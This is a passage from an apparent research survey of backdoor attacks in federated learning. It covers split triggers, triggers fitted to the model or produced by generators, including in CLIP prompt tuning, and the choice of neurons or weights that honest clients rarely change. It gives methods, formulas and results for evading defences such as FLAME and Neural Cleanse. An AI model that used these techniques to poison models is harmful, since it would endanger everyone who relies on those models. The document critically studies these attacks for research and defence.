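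The combinations used in FCBA did better than a plain split. On CIFAR-10, 14 clients with different combinations beat 14 clients with the whole trigger with every seed, by 1.0 point at the end of the attack and 9.1 points after 100 honest rounds. Lian and colleagues call this gain an order of magnitude smaller than the effect of adding attackers. That understates the later gain a little, since 9.1 points is about a sixth of the 58.2 points gained by using 14 attackers instead of one. The combinations seem to help the backdoor last, but much less than the extra attackers do.

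Overlap also helped in a simpler version with four attackers, each of whom had two neighbouring pieces of the trigger. On CIFAR-10, this backdoor's success rate after 100 honest rounds was 10 to 14 points higher than that of a backdoor made from separate pieces. It lasted about as well as a backdoor trained on the whole trigger, with half as many altered pixels.

### What the model learns from the pieces

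Xie and colleagues showed a handwritten 4 that the model classified correctly when any one of the trigger's four bars was added, but as a 2 when all four were. The example seemed to support the assumption that the model learns one trigger made of four parts.

Lian and colleagues tested every combination of pieces. For each model, they divided the success rate of the best single piece by that of the whole trigger:

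$$r = \frac{\max_i S(\text{piece } i)}{S(\text{whole trigger})}$$

The median ratio of the best single piece's success rate to the whole trigger's was 0.86 for models trained on pieces and 0.19 for models trained on the whole trigger. At these ratios, if the whole trigger worked 90% of the time, the best piece would work about 77% of the time in the first case and 17% in the second. In 19 of the 60 models trained on pieces, one piece alone worked at least 80% of the time.

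No malicious client trains the model on an example that requires more than one piece of the trigger. A client with the top-left bar, for instance, trains the model to associate that bar alone with the target class. The global model therefore learns several triggers that partly work on their own and usually work better together.

Lian and colleagues also looked for models that required the whole trigger, meaning they responded to it at least 80% of the time and to every smaller combination of its parts at most 20% of the time. No model met this standard, including those trained on the whole trigger.

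A defender who tests only the whole trigger could therefore overlook a piece that still works. Lian and colleagues examined 15 papers that used the distributed attack to test a defence or as a comparison for another attack. None reported how well the individual pieces worked.

### Pieces in the corners

The split attack worked better when the pieces of the trigger were farther apart. The usual layout puts all four bars within a few pixels of one another. After 100 honest rounds on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, this layout left the split attack 9.6 points behind an attack in which the same attackers used the whole trigger. The split attack was 3.8 points ahead with the bars eight pixels apart, and 16.6 points ahead with one bar in each corner of the image.

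Moving the bars to the corners raised the success of attackers who used the whole trigger by only 2.3 points, but raised that of the split attack by 28.5. With the corner layout, splitting also helped in three other settings. After 100 honest rounds, the split attack led by 10.0 points on VGG-11, 18.5 on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on German traffic signs, and it was ahead with every seed.

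Xie and colleagues, by contrast, had found that both the initial success rate and the persistence were low on all three image datasets when they put the pieces in the four corners. They suggested that a convolutional network, which processes small areas at a time, could not connect pieces so far apart. But if each piece can work as a trigger on its own, the network may not need to connect them.

The two experiments also used different schedules. Xie and colleagues had each attacker send one greatly enlarged update, while Lian and colleagues tested the corner layout with ordinary-sized updates over many rounds. This difference might explain the disagreement, but nobody has tested it directly. The corner layout also failed for Lian and colleagues on the small convolutional networks, where the split attack was about 63 points behind when the attack ended. They used the short local training there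 and did not repeat the test with longer training.

The corner layout changes both the distance between the pieces and their position in the image, so it is also unclear which is responsible. *ADCA* (2026) says that nobody had systematically studied how best to divide a trigger, and proposes varying the location and size of the pieces and the gap between them. Moving the whole group around the image while keeping the distances fixed would help separate the effect of position from that of distance.

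### Do split triggers evade defences?

Lian and colleagues tested Multi-Krum, clipping with added noise, and two other defences. FLAME groups similar updates, then clips them and adds noise, and FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from its own clean data. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, in per cent, with four attackers and the usual compact layout:

| Defence | Attack success, whole trigger | Attack success, pieces | Malicious acceptance rate, whole trigger | Malicious acceptance rate, pieces |
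|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 9.4 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| FLAME | 27.7 | 8.8 | 21.8 | 16.6 |
| FLTrust | 20.6 | 6.6 | 63.5 | 58.2 |
| Clipping and noise | 71.5 | 60.7 | 100 | 100 |

Splitting did not make the malicious updates harder to filter, and if anything, these defences worked better against split triggers. Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust also kept every attack below 3% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Those runs are weaker evidence about splitting because they used the small convolutional networks, where the split attack often failed even without a defence.

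These results weaken the original claim of stealth, but Lian and colleagues did not test it directly because they did not run RFA or FoolsGold. They also did not run the four defences against trigger pieces in the corners, where a split attack is strongest.

They used the corner layout to test whether the server could repair a backdoored model with 100 clean images. Retraining the model, with or without first removing some of its neurons, left the backdoors almost intact. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it, worked much better but lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points.

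With the compact layout on ResNet-18, Neural Cleanse reduced the split backdoor's success from 86.4% to 11.7%, and the success of the backdoor trained on the whole trigger from 87.0% to 20.9%. With the corner layout, the split backdoor fell only from 92.7% to 58.4%, while the whole-trigger backdoor fell from 85.7% to 35.4%. The split backdoor survived better with every seed, and its lead grew from 7.1 to 23.0 points. Lian and colleagues do not know why. No repair disabled the whole trigger but left a single piece working, an outcome they had worried about.

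### How far the results reach, and what to report

The experiments cover patch triggers in image classifiers, with four pieces, and the attacks without a defence all used plain averaging. They do not cover natural features like those in *FedTrojan*, or triggers that the attacker adapts to the model. The finding about extra attackers is the most secure, because it held with every seed across many settings. The corner results come from the exploratory runs and depend on five seeds each. If splitting had no effect, all five seeds would still agree on the direction of the difference with probability

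$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 6.25\%$$

That is slightly above the usual 5% threshold for a single comparison. The results went in the same direction on several datasets, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but those comparisons were not fully independent.

Lian and colleagues ask researchers who claim that a split helps to include the same number of attackers with the whole trigger, in the same layout. They also want papers to report:

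- how many malicious clients took part in each round, and how much data they poisoned
- where the pieces were and how long the malicious clients trained
- the success rate of single pieces and smaller combinations, including after a defence or repair
- the success rate after a period of honest training, with the clean accuracy at the same point
- the malicious acceptance rate of any defence
- the result for each seed, since split attacks often either work well or fail completely

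Of the 15 papers that Lian and colleagues examined, four did not report how many clients carried out the distributed attack. Eight did not make clear whether those clients took part in every round or only when the server picked them.

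## How do attackers learn a trigger from the model itself?

A malicious client has a copy of the global model, so it can calculate a trigger from the model instead of choosing one in advance. Such a trigger pushes inputs towards the target class even before poisoning, so the poisoning needs to change the weights less. Attacks built on this idea often beat fixed triggers, especially when the server has a defence. But part of their success comes from the trigger alone rather than from a backdoor. In three papers that measured this, the trigger made an unpoisoned model misclassify inputs roughly half to three quarters of the time in the main experiments.

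### Fitting the trigger, then the weights

When the trigger depends on the model, the attacker has to solve a problem with two levels. Let $\tau$ be the trigger and $D_\tau$ a set of images that carry it and have the target class as their label. The attacker wants

$$\min_w \; L(w; D_{\text{clean}}) + \lambda\, L(w; D_{\tau^*(w)}), \qquad \tau^*(w) = \arg\min_{\tau \in T} L(w; D_\tau)$$

The inner problem, on the right, is to find the trigger that works best on a given model. The set $T$ contains the triggers the attacker allows, such as those that change only a few pixels. The outer problem is to find weights that handle both clean images and images with that trigger. The two problems depend on each other because changing the weights changes which trigger works best.

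In *FTA*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) divide their attack into two problems, fitting the trigger and training the model. Alternating between them made training unstable, so the malicious client first fits the trigger to a fixed model and then trains the model with the trigger fixed. They argue that local training is too short to move the weights far from the ones the trigger was made for.

Here is one such step with small numbers. Suppose a model looks at three pixels and chooses the target class whenever this score reaches 1:

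$$\text{score} = 0.2\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2 + 0.6\,x_3$$

A clean image with pixels (1, 0, 0) scores 0.2. The attacker may switch on only one more pixel. Switching on the second would raise the score to 0.3, and switching on the third would raise it to 0.8, so the attacker picks the third in the inner step. In the outer step, the malicious client raises the third weight from 0.6 to 0.8. The triggered image now scores 1, and the clean image still scores 0.2.

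An attacker who had settled on the second pixel in advance would need to raise its weight by 0.7, 3.5 times the increase the fitted trigger needs. If nine honest clients don't change these weights, averaging shrinks the two increases to 0.02 for the fitted trigger and 0.07 for the fixed one. The global model then gives the fitted trigger 0.82 and the fixed one 0.37. Neither backdoor works yet, but the fitted one is much closer to working.

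Suppose that honest training in the next round lowers the third weight to 0.5 and raises the second to 0.7. Unlike an attacker with a fixed trigger, this attacker can move the trigger to the second pixel, where the image scores 0.9, only 0.1 short of the required score.

In a real network, the attacker uses the gradient to find the best pixel, because it can't read the answer directly from the weights. The gradient measures how much the loss changes when each pixel changes slightly. Ordinary training uses the same calculation for the weights.

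### The resemblance to adversarial examples

The inner step is also the usual way to make an adversarial example, an input altered so that an unpoisoned model misclassifies it. In both cases, the attacker changes the input and keeps the model's weights fixed.

Someone who makes an adversarial example has to take the model as it is, while a malicious client can change the model as well as the trigger. Changing the model can turn a trigger that works half the time into one that works nearly always. But the client also has a harder task, because a trigger fitted to this round's model has to work on the next one, after the server has averaged in the other clients' updates.

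Attackers differ mainly in what they ask of the trigger beyond reaching the target class. (Some fit it to excite a selected neuron instead, and an attack called F3BA fits the trigger while also flipping the signs of some weights.)

### A trigger that keeps the update ordinary

In *Concealing Backdoor Model Updates in Federated Learning by Trigger-Optimized Data Poisoning*, Zhang, Gong and Reiter (2024) assume that the attacker can only poison data, for instance because local training runs inside protected hardware. In each round, their attack, DPOT, finds the pixels that most affect the loss across the malicious clients' images and adjusts the values of those pixels. The trigger's position, shape and colours therefore come from the current model.

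The reason this could hide an attack is fairly simple. Suppose triggered images have a weight of $\alpha$ in the malicious client's training and clean images have the rest. The gradient that moves the client's weights is then

$$g_{\text{mal}} = (1-\alpha)\, g_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, g_{\text{trigger}}$$

If the model already assigns triggered images to the target class, there is little error left to correct, so $g_{\text{trigger}}$ is close to zero. The malicious client then moves the weights in nearly the same direction as an honest client with the same clean images would. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression, a much simpler model than a neural network.

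If $g_{\text{trigger}}$ is exactly zero, the update is perfectly hidden, but the model learns nothing about the trigger from it. The attack therefore needs a trigger that works well enough to keep the update ordinary but that training can still make more effective.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, two of 50 clients were malicious, all clients took part in every round, and the trigger covered 25 of 1,024 pixels. With plain averaging, DPOT and a fixed patch of the same size both ended at 100% success, but DPOT reached it sooner. DPOT's success rate averaged 99% over all rounds, compared with 88% for the fixed patch.

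The differences were larger with defences. Against FLAME, DPOT reached 60% and the fixed patch 19%. Against FLAIR, which weights clients by how well the signs of their changes match the previous global update, DPOT reached 62% and the fixed patch 15%. Against the other defences, the fixed patch mostly needed more attackers, and it too reached 100% against all of them when 10% of clients were malicious.

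The result also depends on trigger size. With nine pixels, DPOT reached 21% against FLAME and 27% against FLAIR. With 100 pixels, about a tenth of the picture, it reached 100% and 99%. The malicious clients kept attacking until training ended, so these figures don't show how long the backdoor would last after they stopped.

### A trigger that survives resistance

A trigger that works well on a malicious client's own model can become much less effective on the global model, because the other clients' training also changes that model. *A3FL* (2023) addresses this problem. It also criticises earlier attacks for fading quickly once the attacker can no longer take part in training.

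The malicious client simulates an opponent by training a copy of the model to classify triggered images correctly. It then adjusts the trigger to work against this copy, trains the copy to resist the new trigger, and repeats. A trigger that still works after these rounds should have a better chance of surviving honest training. The attack changes only the trigger's pixel values, not its shape or position.

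The idea is plausible, but the copy resists one particular trigger that honest clients never see. Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody has shown the resistant copy to be closer to the next global model than the ordinary local model. In their experiments, triggers fitted without this extra step transferred well.

They also reran A3FL under their own conditions, with two malicious clients out of 50 and no changes to local training. It reached 48.9% on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, about half of what the fixed patch achieved. A3FL was designed to use model poisoning as well, so these conditions put it at a disadvantage, but the result still shows that a fitted trigger can perform worse than a fixed one.

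### A faint trigger for every image

A single pattern has to work on every picture. The attacker can instead train a generator, a second network that takes a picture and produces faint noise for that picture alone:

$$x' = x + g(x), \qquad \lVert g(x) \rVert \le \epsilon$$

The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the noise faint. Each picture carries a different pattern, which makes it harder for a defender to reconstruct a common trigger.

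In *IBA* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), the malicious client first returns clean updates while it trains a trigger generator to fool its local model. It starts poisoning only once the generator succeeds. During poisoning, the attacker gradually lowers the limit on the trigger's noise from 0.3 to 0.05 per pixel, so the trigger becomes fainter as the model learns to respond to it. The client retrains the generator from time to time because the global model keeps changing.

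Ten of 200 clients took part in each round, and one malicious client took part every ten rounds, so only about one update in 100 was malicious. The attack still succeeded 87.1% of the time on CIFAR-10, 99.1% on MNIST and 94.2% on Tiny ImageNet. Some defences worked. Krum held the success rate to 27.1% on CIFAR-10 and 14.1% on MNIST, but the rates rose to 50.3% and 87.5% when the attacker constrained the size of the malicious change.

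In the 250 rounds after the attacker left, IBA's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell only from 87.5% to 83.2%, while that of a distributed attack with a split trigger fell from 69.6% to 42.6%. On MNIST, the rates fell from 99.9% to 99.1% and from 99.7% to 38.6%, respectively. But in this test IBA also confined the poisoning to weights that honest clients rarely change. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the generator without that restriction, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the persistence came from the trigger.

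Qiao and colleagues designed the generator in FTA to give a triggered picture features inside the network that resemble those of an ordinary picture of the target class. The upper layers already connect those features with the target class, so the attacker doesn't have to build a new connection. In their plots of the last convolutional layer's outputs, pictures with a fixed square trigger form a separate cluster, while FTA's pictures overlap with clean pictures of the target class.

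With one malicious client among the ten in each attack round, FTA reached 83% success on CIFAR-10 after 50 rounds, about 60 points above the average of the other attacks. Its average success across four datasets later stayed above 97%. FLAME reduced its success by about 20 points on Fashion-MNIST but hardly affected it on CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet. To test persistence, Qiao and colleagues ended the attack after 100 attack rounds, or earlier if success reached 95%. Honest updates then gradually weakened the backdoor.

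As Qiao and colleagues lowered the limit on the noise to make it fainter, the attack's success rate eventually fell close to zero on three of the datasets. Noise too faint for people to see in colour photographs was still easy to see on the plain backgrounds of handwriting and clothing images.

### Triggers for several target classes

An attacker may want to wait until later to choose which wrong class the model should predict. *Venomancer* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses a generator that takes both a picture and a target class, so one backdoor can make the model assign a picture to any class the attacker names. A separate term in the generator's training rewards noise that keeps the picture close to the original.

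After 900 rounds, Venomancer's success rate was above 95% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and about 90% on Fashion-MNIST. Only two of the 100 clients were malicious, but both took part in every round with eight others, so the attacker supplied 20% of the updates. The attack also continued throughout training, so the results don't show whether the backdoor would last after the attack stopped.

Nguyen and colleagues compared this with a version of A3FL that they adapted to several targets by giving each triggered picture a random target class. The adapted version stayed near 10%. That comparison isn't very informative, since a single pattern can't indicate which of ten classes the attacker wants.

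Hao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation*, calculate a separate trigger for every class. Their method is unusual because the attacker never changes a label. To make the trigger for "ship", malicious clients take pictures of ships and look for faint noise that makes the model even more certain that they are ships:

$$\delta_c^* = \arg\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \sum_{x \text{ in class } c} L\big(f(x + \delta),\, c\big)$$

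The noise ends up containing strong features that the model associates with ships, so when the attacker adds it to a picture of a dog, the model tends to classify the picture as a ship. The malicious clients average their triggers, much as the server averages models, so that each trigger reflects all of their data. They do all of this only once the global model has nearly finished learning.

With 30% of 100 clients malicious and similar data on every client, the ten triggers had an average success rate of 88.8% on CIFAR-10, ranging from 79.1% to 95.3%. The average rose to 93.7% with non-IID data. Hao and colleagues also report 90.9% under FLAME. Here too, the malicious clients kept attacking until the end of training.

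The attack's success rate remained high even when only 1% of clients were malicious, although the server would rarely have selected the single malicious client. Hao and colleagues therefore tested whether the attack needed the poisoning at all.

### A trigger that stands apart from the main task

The methods above mostly rely on features the model already uses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, see this as a weakness. If the backdoor shares features with the main task, they argue, honest training on the main task will keep disturbing it. Their trigger has to make the model's output for a triggered picture as different as possible from its output for the clean one:

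$$T^* = \arg\max_T \sum_x d\big(f(x+T),\, f(x)\big)$$

$f$ gives the model's scores for all classes, and $d$ increases with the angle between the two score vectors. The target class doesn't appear in this formula. The malicious client uses it only when training the weights to connect the trigger with that class, with a penalty that keeps the model near the global one. Wang and colleagues call this a min-max method because one step maximises and the other minimises, although the two steps have different objectives.

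A word can't be changed by a tiny amount, so for text the attacker measures which positions in a sentence most affect the model's output and puts rare words there.

The inequality from the discussion of fixed triggers implies that a smaller change to the weights can be enough if the output needs to shift less, or if triggered and clean inputs produce more different activations. DPOT and the generators reduce the required shift, while the min-max method seems to increase the difference in activations. The inequality applies only loosely to the min-max method, because it concerns the activations that enter a layer, while the method separates the network's final scores.

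One malicious client out of 200, taking part every ten rounds for 200 rounds, reached 95.7% on CIFAR-10 and 90.9% on Tiny ImageNet with non-IID data. To test persistence, Wang and colleagues removed the attackers after round 400 with FLAME as the defence. The backdoor remained effective for more than 1,000 rounds, while the older attacks faded. (The fixed patch had little to lose, since it managed only 9.3% under FLAME in their main comparison.)

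The evidence that the method beats other fitted triggers is weaker. In that comparison it scored between 99.75% and 100% without a defence and under six defences, while A3FL scored between 99.95% and 100%. Wang and colleagues write that A3FL is inconsistent and that defences such as FLAME easily weaken it, but in their own table A3FL scores 100% under FLAME. They also found that adding the min-max trigger made A3FL work faster and last longer, which is better evidence for the method than the final scores.

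In the same table, the fixed patch reaches just 9.4% without any defence, whereas Zhang and colleagues got 100% from a fixed patch with two malicious clients out of 50. Their clients took part in every round and the two set-ups differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that the apparent advantage of a fitted trigger may depend heavily on how well the researchers ran the fixed-patch attack they compared it with.

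### When clients train only a prompt

Large pretrained models are expensive to retrain, so clients can leave the model frozen and train only a small addition to it. In federated prompt tuning, this addition is a prompt, a short series of numbers that takes the place of words such as "a photo of a". The experiments below use CLIP, a model that compares pictures with descriptions. It scores each class $c$ by how closely the picture matches that class's text:

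$$\text{score}_c(x) = \cos\big(f_I(x),\, f_T(c; P)\big)$$

The picture encoder $f_I$ and the text encoder $f_T$ never change. The clients train only the prompt $P$, and the server sees nothing else.

This leaves the update little capacity to carry a backdoor, but it removes one of the attacker's main difficulties. In ordinary federated learning, the model keeps changing, so a trigger fitted to it becomes less effective. Here, the part of the model that processes the picture stays fixed throughout training, so the attacker can prepare a trigger beforehand and expect it to keep working.

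In *ShadowFPT*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) use a patch in the corner of the picture as the trigger. The attacker fits the patch so that the encoder's output for a triggered picture moves towards the text of the target class, and its inner layers respond as they do to real pictures of that class. The attacker can fit the patch on the malicious client's own pictures or on public ones unrelated to the task. Once training begins, the malicious client adjusts the patch to the current global prompt in every round, then trains its own prompt on clean and triggered pictures.

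Zhai and colleagues tested ShadowFPT with 20 clients, one of them malicious, and all of them took part in each of the 20 rounds. Every client had five classes that no other client had. On Caltech101, a set of pictures of everyday objects, ShadowFPT succeeded 90.4% of the time on average across nine ways of combining the updates, compared with 19.8% for A3FL, the strongest earlier attack. Over three datasets and three kinds of prompt, the averages were 97.7% for ShadowFPT and 34.6% for the best earlier attack in each case. The version of ShadowFPT that used only the malicious client's own pictures did almost as well, at 95.6%.

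Clean accuracy was at most 2.3 points lower than under the best earlier attack, except on flowers with text prompts, where it was 5.8 points lower. No defence brought the attack's average success rate below 96%. In a plot of the clients' prompts, the malicious prompt lay among the honest ones, whereas prompts from earlier attacks were separate from them.

The advantage over earlier attacks is very large, but most of them were built for settings where the attacker can change a whole network. They may do badly here just because a prompt has little room for what they add. The experiment also ends with the malicious client still active, so it doesn't show how long the poisoned prompt would last after that client stops participating.

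### How much does the poisoning add?

If a fitted trigger is partly an adversarial example, a high success rate doesn't prove that the attacker planted much of a backdoor. The natural test is to fit a trigger in the same way to a model that only honest clients have trained. The contribution of the poisoning is then

$$\text{gain} = S(\text{poisoned model}) - S(\text{honest model})$$

where $S$ is the success rate of the fitted trigger on each model. Zhang and colleagues, Hao and colleagues, and Zhai and colleagues all report figures of this kind, in per cent:

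| Attack and setting | Trigger alone | With poisoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPOT, CIFAR-10, plain averaging | 55.6 | 100 | 44.4 |
| DPOT, Fashion-MNIST, plain averaging | 58.8 | 97.7 | 38.9 |
| DPOT, FEMNIST (handwriting), plain averaging | 54.0 | 99.7 | 45.7 |
| DPOT, CIFAR-10, FLAIR | 54.1 | 62.3 | 8.2 |
| DPOT, CIFAR-10, FLAME | 28.1 | 59.8 | 31.7 |
| Multi-target triggers, CIFAR-10, plain averaging | 77.4 | 88.8 | 11.4 |
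| ShadowFPT, Caltech101, average of nine rules | 49.8 | 90.4 | 40.6 |

With plain averaging, poisoning clearly matters to DPOT, raising its attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 55.6% to 100%. The multi-target triggers were already much closer to 100% without poisoning, and poisoning closed only about half of the remaining gap, even though 30% of the clients were malicious.

Including the baseline changes the FLAIR result the most. DPOT reached 62% against FLAIR, but its trigger alone reached 54% on an honest model trained with the same defence, so FLAIR seems to have stopped most of what the malicious updates could add. For FLAME, the gain from poisoning depends on which rounds we count. It was 31.7 points in the last five rounds but 5.1 points averaged over all of training, where the trigger alone reached 51.0% and poisoning raised that to 56.1%.

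Zhang and colleagues take the rise in attack success under every defence as evidence that DPOT hides its updates. That seems right for most defences, but a gain of a few points is weak evidence. The malicious acceptance rate would be more direct evidence.

The other two baselines may be too low. Hao and colleagues fitted triggers in one training run and tested them on a separately trained model. Triggers fitted directly to the second model might have done better. In the ShadowFPT test, "without injection" removes the whole second stage of the attack, which includes both poisoning and adjusting the patch to the current prompt. A patch that the attacker kept adjusting to an honest prompt might have succeeded more than 49.8% of the time, and the gain from poisoning would then be smaller than 40.6 points.

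*IBA* also reports a baseline, but it is hard to interpret. Without an attack, the success rates are 9.5% on CIFAR-10, 9.3% on MNIST and 0.6% on Tiny ImageNet, about chance for 10, 10 and 200 classes. The paper doesn't specify which trigger was used. Its method trains the generator against an honest local model, with a success threshold of 85% for that stage. A generator that meets this threshold should do far better than chance on an honest global model, at least at the stronger noise level it starts with. The low figures probably come from a trigger that was not fitted to the model.

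The main experiments in *FTA*, *Venomancer* and the min-max paper don't test the trigger on an honest model as a baseline. This test would be especially useful for the min-max method, whose trigger is designed only to change the output, not to produce a particular class. If that trigger has little effect on an honest model, its high success rate on the attacked model would be better evidence of a real backdoor than the same rate from DPOT.

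A misread stop sign is equally dangerous either way, so the distinction may not matter to the attacker. It matters to the server because a client can calculate an adversarial trigger from the global model while sending only honest updates, so no filter on updates can prevent it. Hao and colleagues suggest checking inputs once the model is in use. For example, when they reduced the precision of the pixel values, their attack's success rate fell from 88.8% to 59.2%, but clean accuracy also fell from 90.6% to 70.4%.

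The same problem affects tests of persistence. If a fitted trigger still works hundreds of rounds after the attackers leave, the backdoor may have lasted, or the trigger may be one that would fool a clean model at that point anyway. Testing the trigger on a model with the same training history but no malicious clients would distinguish the two explanations.

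## How do attackers find neurons tied to the target class?

In published attacks, the attacker chooses which neurons will carry the backdoor by measuring how strongly each neuron is connected to its neighbours, how active it is, how much changing it would help the backdoor, or how little it has changed in recent rounds. In the experiments, choosing neurons well made backdoors last longer and did less damage to clean accuracy. It is much less clear that the chosen neurons are special, because backdoors also worked through neurons picked at random or not picked at all.

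### The Trojaning attack

Neuron selection for backdoor attacks began outside federated learning. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) considered an attacker who downloads a published model, adds a backdoor and publishes the altered copy. The attacker has the whole model but none of its training data.

Gu and colleagues had looked for trigger neurons in a model that already had a backdoor. Liu and colleagues chose the neuron first and built the backdoor around it:

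1. Choose a neuron, usually in one of the middle layers.
2. Pick a shape and position for the trigger, such as a small logo, and adjust its pixels until they excite the neuron as much as possible.
3. Make substitute training data. For a face-recognition model, this means adjusting an average face until the model confidently takes it for a particular person, and repeating this for every person the model knows.
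4. Retrain the layers above the neuron on these pictures, with and without the trigger, so that the excited neuron leads to the target class.

They chose the neuron with the strongest connections to the layer below. If $W_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ in that layer to neuron $j$, the score of neuron $j$ is

$$s_j = \sum_i |W_{ij}|$$

Some neurons hardly responded however long the attackers adjusted the trigger, and these neurons had weak connections. The middle layers worked best because neurons near the input respond to only a small part of the trigger, and choosing neurons near the output leaves few layers to retrain.

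The paper illustrates the method with a numerical example. A plain logo gives the chosen neuron an activation of 0.1, and the fitted logo raises this to 10. Retraining then raises the weight from the neuron to the target class from 0.5 to 1. Together, these changes raise the neuron's contribution to the target class's score from 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to 10 × 1 = 10. Retraining also lowers other weights that lead to the target class, because otherwise the model would start to classify ordinary pictures as the target person.

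In the face-recognition model, a trigger fitted to the best-connected neuron in one layer raised its activation from 0 to 107. The attack succeeded on 91.6% of triggered pictures from the original dataset, and clean accuracy was 71.7%. With a randomly chosen neuron, those figures were 47.4% and 57.3%. The comparison covers only two neurons, and the trigger did not raise the random one's activation at all, so a typical neuron might have done better.

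Using more neurons didn't help. The attack's success rate on the face model fell from 86.8% with one neuron to 81.3% with two and 53.4% with the whole layer, probably because a whole layer includes neurons that are hard to activate. On a smaller speech-recognition model, the number of neurons made no difference.

When Liu and colleagues fitted the trigger directly to the target class's output neuron, the attack succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 100% for an inner neuron. But the output neuron has no layers above it to retrain, so the attack amounted to an adversarial patch on a nearly unchanged model. The gap is therefore better evidence for the value of retraining than for the value of inner neurons.

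### Why averaging makes this harder

The attacker in that scenario makes the final changes to the model, whereas in federated learning, averaging dilutes the attacker's change. If one of ten equally weighted clients raises the weight in the example from 0.5 to 1 and the others leave it at 0.5, the average is 0.55, and the excited neuron contributes 10 × 0.55 = 5.5 instead of 10.

The honest clients also train the layers below the neuron, so the trigger may activate it less strongly in the next round. If its activation falls from 10 to 6, its contribution falls to 3.3. The attacker therefore has to preserve both the trigger's effect on the neuron and the neuron's connection to the target class.

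A fitted trigger still helps a great deal. After averaging, the fitted logo contributes 5.5, while the plain logo, with its activation of 0.1, would contribute only 0.055. But most of that 5.5 comes from the trigger itself, since the fitted logo would have contributed 5 without any poisoning.

Gong and colleagues brought the idea into federated learning in 2022 with fitted triggers they called model-dependent. Each malicious client fits its own patch and trains on images that carry it, and the attacker combines all the patches to trigger the backdoor. According to Hao and colleagues, the malicious clients behave honestly until the global model has almost finished learning. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already found that backdoors planted in very early rounds fade quickly.

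Accounts differ on what the attackers fit the patches to. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) describes what seems to be the same attack, in which the attacker feeds pictures of the target class to the global model and looks for the neuron most sensitive to that class, judging by its connected weights and how often it becomes active. The malicious clients fit their patches to excite that neuron and train only the layers from there to the output. This is close to the Trojaning attack, except that the choice of neuron depends on the target class.

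Hao and colleagues describe the patch as maximising the probability of the target class without using any inner neuron. That would make it an ordinary fitted trigger. Output neurons gave a poor result in the Trojaning paper, but we can't infer from this which version is better here, because a malicious client can retrain the whole model afterwards.

According to another survey, *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* (2023), model-dependent triggers are more likely to work in the malicious client's model before the server combines the updates. They must also work after averaging, which is harder.

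A later attack uses a chain of neurons instead of a single one. In *Infighting in the Dark* (2024), several attackers who don't cooperate plant backdoors with different target classes. Each trains a detector to recognise triggered pictures and adjusts the trigger until the detector no longer recognises them. The triggered pictures should then activate the same path through the network as ordinary pictures of the target class. Like the generator in FTA, this attack uses connections that honest clients need for their own data and have no reason to remove.

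### Choosing places that honest clients leave alone

A neuron that responds strongly to the trigger is of little use if honest clients keep changing it. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 attack, DeepMP, that took this into account. The attack used the Hessian, which measures how the loss curves as the weights change, to find parts of the network that mattered little to the main task, and put the backdoor there.

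*Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler measure and combines it with a test of how useful each neuron would be for the backdoor. The paper uses "neuron" to mean one cell of a weight matrix, so its method selects single connections. The attacker controls one client and knows nothing about the other clients' data or how the server combines updates. This client trains honestly at first and keeps a copy of each global model it receives.

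The redundancy score of weight $w_i$ is its largest change between successive global models over the last $\tau$ rounds:

$$\varepsilon_i = \max_{0 \le s < \tau} \left| w_i^{\,t-s} - w_i^{\,t-s-1} \right|$$

A low score means that the weight hardly changes, and so is probably redundant for the main task. The sensitivity score compares two gradients:

$$\chi_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{triggered}} \left| \frac{\partial L(x, y_{\text{target}})}{\partial w_i} \right| \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{clean}} \left| \frac{\partial L(x, y)}{\partial w_i} \right|$$

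The first average, over $m$ triggered inputs, measures how strongly a small change to the weight would affect the backdoor. The second, over $n$ clean inputs with their correct labels, measures how strongly the same change would affect the main task. The attacker wants a low redundancy score and a high sensitivity score.

Here is how this works with four weights from one layer and three rounds of history:

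| Weight | Changes in the last three rounds | Redundancy score | Gradient, triggered | Gradient, clean | Sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.30, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.00, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.20, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.30 |

Suppose the attacker keeps the half of the weights with the lowest redundancy scores, A and C, and the half with the highest sensitivity scores, A and B. Only A is in both halves, and D is in neither. B would be a good place to build the backdoor, but honest clients change it too much. C hardly changes, but the trigger has almost no influence on it.

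The malicious client trains its whole model normally, then freezes every weight except A and trains A on a mixture of clean and triggered inputs. Suppose this changes A by 0.1 in the global model after averaging. If the attacker had made the same change to B, a single round of honest training that moved B by 0.3 in the other direction would have erased it. Honest training moves A by only 0.02 per round, so erasing the change to A takes at least five rounds.

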